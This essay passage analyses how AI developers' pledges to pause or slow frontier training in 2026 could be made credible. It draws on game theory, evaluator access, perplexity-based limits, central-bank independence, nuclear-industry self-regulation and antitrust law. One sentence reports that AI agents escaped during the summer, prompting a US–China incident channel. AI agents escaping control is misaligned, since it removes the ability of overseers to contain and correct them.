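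Anthropic kept its limits and sued. In March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the designation, and on 27 August she ruled it illegal. She found that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising the government, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. But the government had also designated the company under a second rule, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors using it in defence work, but other agencies can still buy it.

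Making a public example of one company is general deterrence, but here it discouraged restraint. Lin's ruling protects a company that criticises the government. The appeals court focused on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so a developer with similar limits could lose defence work even if it never mentioned them in public. It would probably not lose its other business, though that was the much larger threat in February.

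The government's resolve was also incomplete. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes a Washington Post report that the Pentagon was still using Claude in late March to support its bombing campaign in Iran. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to force Anthropic to supply its technology. Lin noted that officials continued to discuss possible work with Anthropic's Mythos model. A rival with an equally useful model might conclude that the Pentagon would struggle to do without that model.

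#### What rivals accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the designation. Altman said the agreement included limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the company added more explicit wording on surveillance a few days later, after public criticism. But OpenAI also accepted the wording Anthropic had resisted, which allowed all lawful uses, so its limits depended more on what the law already forbade.

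Anthropic's stand probably made it harder for OpenAI to sign an agreement that didn't mention surveillance or weapons, but it didn't lead OpenAI to refuse the work. This resembles the game of chicken, except that OpenAI adopted some of Anthropic's language when it took the work. A government also loses less by punishing one supplier when it has a second.

The dispute didn't isolate Anthropic for long outside defence. Four days after the appeals court ruled against the company, Amodei signed the Accord alongside Trump. The episode also shows that observers may predict badly if they judge a developer's resolve from a single decision. On 24 February, three days before the designation, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, which competition had made harder to keep. Within a week, it kept a different promise at the risk of losing a large customer.

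### Governments watching each other

European firmness has not visibly changed the Trump administration's position. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the EU failed to win Trump over to a global agreement on AI and renewed its efforts after the November elections weakened him. The EU seems to expect American voters to do more than its own example to change US policy. Virkkunen is pursuing the agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

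The effect of American pressure on Europe is harder to assess. Trump's outburst over the Google fine did not silence the Commission, since Regnier threatened to recall models about six weeks later. It may have made the AI Office more cautious about moving from questions to penalties, but the office would have behaved the same way if it was still gathering evidence.

Europe's postponement also doesn't seem to have given American opponents of regulation much of an argument. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, argues against separate state laws because of cost and conflicting requirements. Trump complained about Europe's fines, which are examples of firmness. Colorado weakened its law in May, before the Omnibus took effect, although European lawmakers had been discussing the delay for months. The two retreats could have a common cause, since companies on both continents were lobbying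 for simpler rules.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open a channel for discussing AI incidents. AI agents had escaped that summer, which gave both governments a reason to want one, so the agreement isn't evidence that either copied the other. It did change what both governments say they will do. The channel could shorten the lag that makes cooperation fragile in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, but only if the governments use it to report incidents they would prefer to hide, and neither has yet shown publicly that it will.

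## What makes a commitment strong enough to move others?

A developer's delay can influence only the rivals who believe it is real, and outsiders had little way to check most of the delays of 2026. OpenAI complained that it had to decide on safety without knowing its rivals' standards, but its rivals have the same problem with OpenAI. Developers could make their promises more persuasive by letting others check them, tying them to what rivals do, handing the decision to someone else, or agreeing on penalties for a company that falls short.

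### Letting others check

Suppose Birch thinks there is a 0.3 chance that Alder will hold back, and Alder then announces a delay. A developer that intends to delay would always announce it, but one that plans to keep training might make the same announcement half the time, for the publicity. Birch's belief rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.46. In the earlier assurance game, Birch holds back only if its belief is above 0.5, so it keeps racing.

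Now suppose an evaluator checks the claim and would expose four out of five false announcements. If the evaluator confirms the delay, Birch's belief rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 0.81, and Birch holds back, even though Alder has given up the same amount as it did without the evaluator.

Anthropic's six-week delay involves several separate claims, and a checker would need different records for each:

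| Claim | Records that would support it | What publishing them could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining was due to start in November | Plans and computer bookings dated before the decision | The size and schedule of the next model |
| It has not started | Logs of the jobs running on the largest clusters | How much computing power Anthropic has |
| Other training did not replace it | Logs of smaller experiments | Research methods |
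| Staff used the time for safety and security | Work records and lists of repairs | Weaknesses that an attacker could use |

A cloud company that rents computers to a developer could tell that the computers were busy, but might not know whether they were training a new model or serving customers. An evaluator working inside the developer is better placed to tell. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any promise about pace verifiable. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying these evaluators can check "nuts and bolts".

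The terms Anthropic gave METR in October suggest how such a check could protect trade secrets. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic considers details of its computing power and training too sensitive to publish, so it gives evaluators extensive access and lets them publish their evidence and conclusions. METR could in principle keep the logs private while reporting that no large pretraining run had begun before a certain date.

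Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* adds that customer data, legally privileged documents and the architecture of the models stay off limits. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier of access, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still need its approval to publish. A rival would learn very little from the silence of one of these evaluators, since the evaluator might have found a problem and failed to get approval to publish it.

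Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But bank examiners answer to the government, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Both companies first sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV. The information they most wanted to protect was sometimes relevant to how dangerous a model was.

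Even perfect verification that one side has stopped doesn't guarantee that the other will show restraint. In the game of chicken, if Birch puts the probability that Alder will hold back at 0.81, racing is worth 3.24 to Birch and holding back only 2.62. A trustworthy report that Alder had stopped would then remove Birch's last reason for caution, the risk that Alder would race too.

### "We will if you will"

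A conditional commitment binds only if named others make or keep a matching one. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each developer gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Suppose Alder can see what Birch does and has bound itself to do the same. Birch can no longer get 4, because Alder will race if Birch does. Birch can only choose between 3 and 1, so it holds back, and Alder avoids the 0 that made holding back risky.

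Anthropic made a conditional offer in June 2026. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the company as saying it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Anthropic wanted several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check the others. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

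A developer that makes such an offer gives up nothing until the rivals accept, and each additional rival it names makes it less likely that all of them will. If a pause depends on four other developers and each has an independent 80% chance of joining, the chance that all four join is 41%. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses the June offer as one that Anthropic would never have to honour, because at least one rival would always refuse. Anthropic could require fewer rivals to join, but each developer left out could use the pause to get ahead.

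Two conditional promises can also fail to slow anyone down. If Alder and Birch each promise to hold back once the other does, both can keep their word and still race forever. Either they need a date or event that requires both to stop at the same time, or one of them has to go first.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, before negotiating with China, partly to show China that the pause is serious. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. The pause would therefore begin whatever China did, but its length would depend on China's response. The option to resume limits the potential loss, though China might take the extra time and give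 nothing in return.

#### Asking for brakes

In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the statement asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research if necessary, but did not ask for a pause. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta.

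The statement gave each company some evidence that people at the others wanted to be able to slow development, which makes it a little more plausible that the industry is in an assurance game. But it didn't bind any company to anything, and the signatories disagreed about what they wanted. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather have a plan than panic.

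#### A limit measured by perplexity

Under Pachocki's November proposal, a developer would stop when its model reached an agreed capability score and continue only after the industry had met an agreed safety milestone. He suggested perplexity as one measure of capability.

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen. If the model gives one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, its perplexity over the two is the square root of 2 × 8, or 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, and a lower score means better predictions.

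In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki reports log-perplexity scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on the company's own code. When OpenAI reached about 0.76, its model began solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects more large changes in ability between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice in which developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. OpenAI later proposed that the test for passing the first limit focus on how well people can monitor the model.

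A shared limit partly settles who goes first. Suppose Alder and Birch agree to stop when a measure falls to 0.70, and Alder is at 0.72 while Birch is at 0.80. Alder stops first, and Birch continues until it also reaches 0.70. Alder may lose its lead, but Birch cannot overtake it on this measure if both keep the agreement.

The measure is the weak point because it covers only pretraining. Pachocki concedes that teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score might have allowed nearly all the progress between those two models.

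Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because companies test on different text and divide it into tokens differently. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, with OpenAI's permission and the same tokens, and reported a score of 0.819. This is a clear case of one developer following another, since Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said the company was supporting OpenAI's initiative. But Microsoft was matching a disclosure, which did not slow anything down.

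Anthropic may have been unable to respond as quickly. It had just sold shares to the public, and thezvi notes that legal restrictions on what it could say would last until 14 December. Publishing a new figure could also invite lawsuits over its omission from the prospectus. There was not yet a limit for anyone to obey. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki did not propose a first number or a date, and according to IBTimes Australia, he did not say who would verify the milestone.

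### Handing over the decision

A developer may sincerely promise to pause and still prefer to continue when the time comes. Economists call this time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) illustrates it with a government that doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain. The government can say it will never pay for flood defences there, but people know it will prefer to protect the houses once they exist, so they build.

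Robert Barro and David Gordon applied the idea to inflation in 1983. In a simple version of their model, a government gains 2 points for each percentage point by which inflation exceeds what people expected, because the surprise temporarily raises employment. It also loses half the square of the inflation rate. The government does best with 2% inflation whatever people expect. People work this out and expect 2%, so there is no surprise and the government scores −2. If it could bind itself to zero inflation, it would score 0. But if people believed a promise of zero, it could score 2 × 2 − 2 = 2 by choosing 2% inflation instead.

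Reputation makes promises credible, but only up to a point. Suppose that after a government breaks a promise on inflation, people expect 2% inflation for one year before trusting it again. If the government values next year at 80% of this one, the lowest inflation rate it can credibly promise is about 0.2%. If it values next year at only 20%, the lowest is about 1.3%. Similarly, an AI developer desperate for its next round of funding might be believed if it promised to delay for two weeks, but not if it promised to stop for a year.

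Many governments have dealt with the problem by giving an independent central bank control of interest rates. Its officials have long terms and a stated goal, and politicians cannot easily dismiss them for an unpopular decision. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and grew no more slowly. Adam Posen objected that independence may not be the cause, since countries with strong opposition to inflation might both create independent banks and keep prices stable.

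An equivalent for an AI developer would be a person or body that could stop a training run, saw the test results directly and could not be removed for using its power. No leading developer has announced anything so strong. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request outside reviews and METR can publish what it finds, but neither power is enough to stop a model. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, but that leaves the decision with people who have a great deal to gain by continuing. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to notice in time and then act.

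The comparison with central banks has limits. Inflation is a published number, while deciding whether a model is too dangerous takes judgement and confidential evidence. A delegate would also do nothing about competitors, because it protects a developer only from its own temptation to break its commitment. If Alder's delegate ordered a pause, Birch could still race, and Alder would have given up the freedom to respond.

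A public regulator could restrain both. The Associated Press reports that Amodei wants legislation to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A regulator enforcing such a law would be closer to an independent central bank than anything a company could set up by itself, as long as politicians did not overrule it whenever it stopped a popular product.

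### Penalties from one's peers

Industries have sometimes tried to regulate themselves, usually after a disaster that damaged the whole industry's reputation. American chemical manufacturers adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main trade association required its members to accept principles and codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. In its early years, the programme had no outside inspections and no real penalty for members that made little effort.

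In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of a voluntary chemical industry programme with other chemical companies, using the toxic releases that factories report to the federal government. Members improved no faster than non-members. King and Lenox argued that without penalties, companies could join for the reputation without improving their performance. The comparison is imperfect because companies chose whether to join, and the programme might have raised expectations of non-members too. The result still gives reason to doubt that signatures on a voluntary AI agreement amount to progress.

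Nuclear power companies set up a tougher system when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO's inspection teams, which include staff from other operators, visit each plant and grade it. Chief executives hear their plants' rankings in front of their peers. The industry's insurer takes the grades into account, so a poor grade can cost a company money as well as embarrass its chief executive.

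| | Responsible Care in its early years | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked | Members assessed themselves | Teams from INPO and other operators |
| What a poor performer faced | Little | Embarrassment before peers and higher insurance costs |
| Who stood behind it | A trade association | An insurer and a federal regulator that could close a plant |

Joseph Rees, who studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), thought it worked because another serious accident anywhere could have ruined every operator. He also stressed the role of the federal regulator. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting enough change. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then put pressure on the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. American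 plants did become more reliable, but every operator belonged to INPO and federal regulation tightened over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused.

AI developers share some of that common fate. Amodei wrote in September that every frontier company should act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it. But AI developers compete for the same customers, so one that helped a rival pass its safety checks might lose business, whereas American power companies in the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies and lost nothing by teaching one another. The White House Accord, with its voluntary controls and company meetings, is closer to Responsible Care than to INPO because it has no penalties, although its outside auditors give it one of INPO's advantages. An insurer that charged more after a bad audit would add another, if it could work out how to price the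 risk of a rare and possibly enormous accident.

### May competitors agree to pause?

Under American law, a joint pause could be illegal even if every company kept it for good reasons. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds automatically. Felstead explains that these include agreements between competitors to limit output, and a pause looks much like such an agreement because the companies would be promising not to develop or sell products.

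Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. An association of engineers once argued that it had to ban competitive bidding because price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might be more sympathetic to concerns about catastrophic AI risks, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and triple damages. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

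Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which developers test models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead considers several versions, and the legal risk rises with the strength of the promise between competitors:

| Arrangement | What binds the developers | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
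|---|---|---|
| Each decides for itself | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each hires the same auditor | Separate contracts that let the auditor trigger pauses | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still restricts another's output |
| All sign a pausing agreement | Promises to each other | High |
| Congress requires a pause at set thresholds | The law | Largely gone |

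The features that would make a pause believable, such as inspections, duties to notify and penalties for cheating, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement. Felstead thinks legislation would be the cleanest solution but doubts it will come soon. He also suggests official guidance on when safety cooperation is lawful. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have been holding a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors.

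In September, Amodei made a narrower request, for a government waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Altman did not think developers needed to wait for an exemption before starting work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed the essay, and that this would make subscriptions worth less. The plaintiffs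 cite the July statement as evidence that the coordination began earlier. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune, to companies asking the government for rules.

The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement from the public record. "Dario is right" includes no date, model or limit on anyone's output. The vagueness that made these endorsements poor evidence of restraint could help the companies in court. A public offer to pause if named rivals do the same is riskier, because a rival that accepts it has arguably made a deal. Anthropic's six-week delay carries much less risk, since the company did not make it depend on anyone else.
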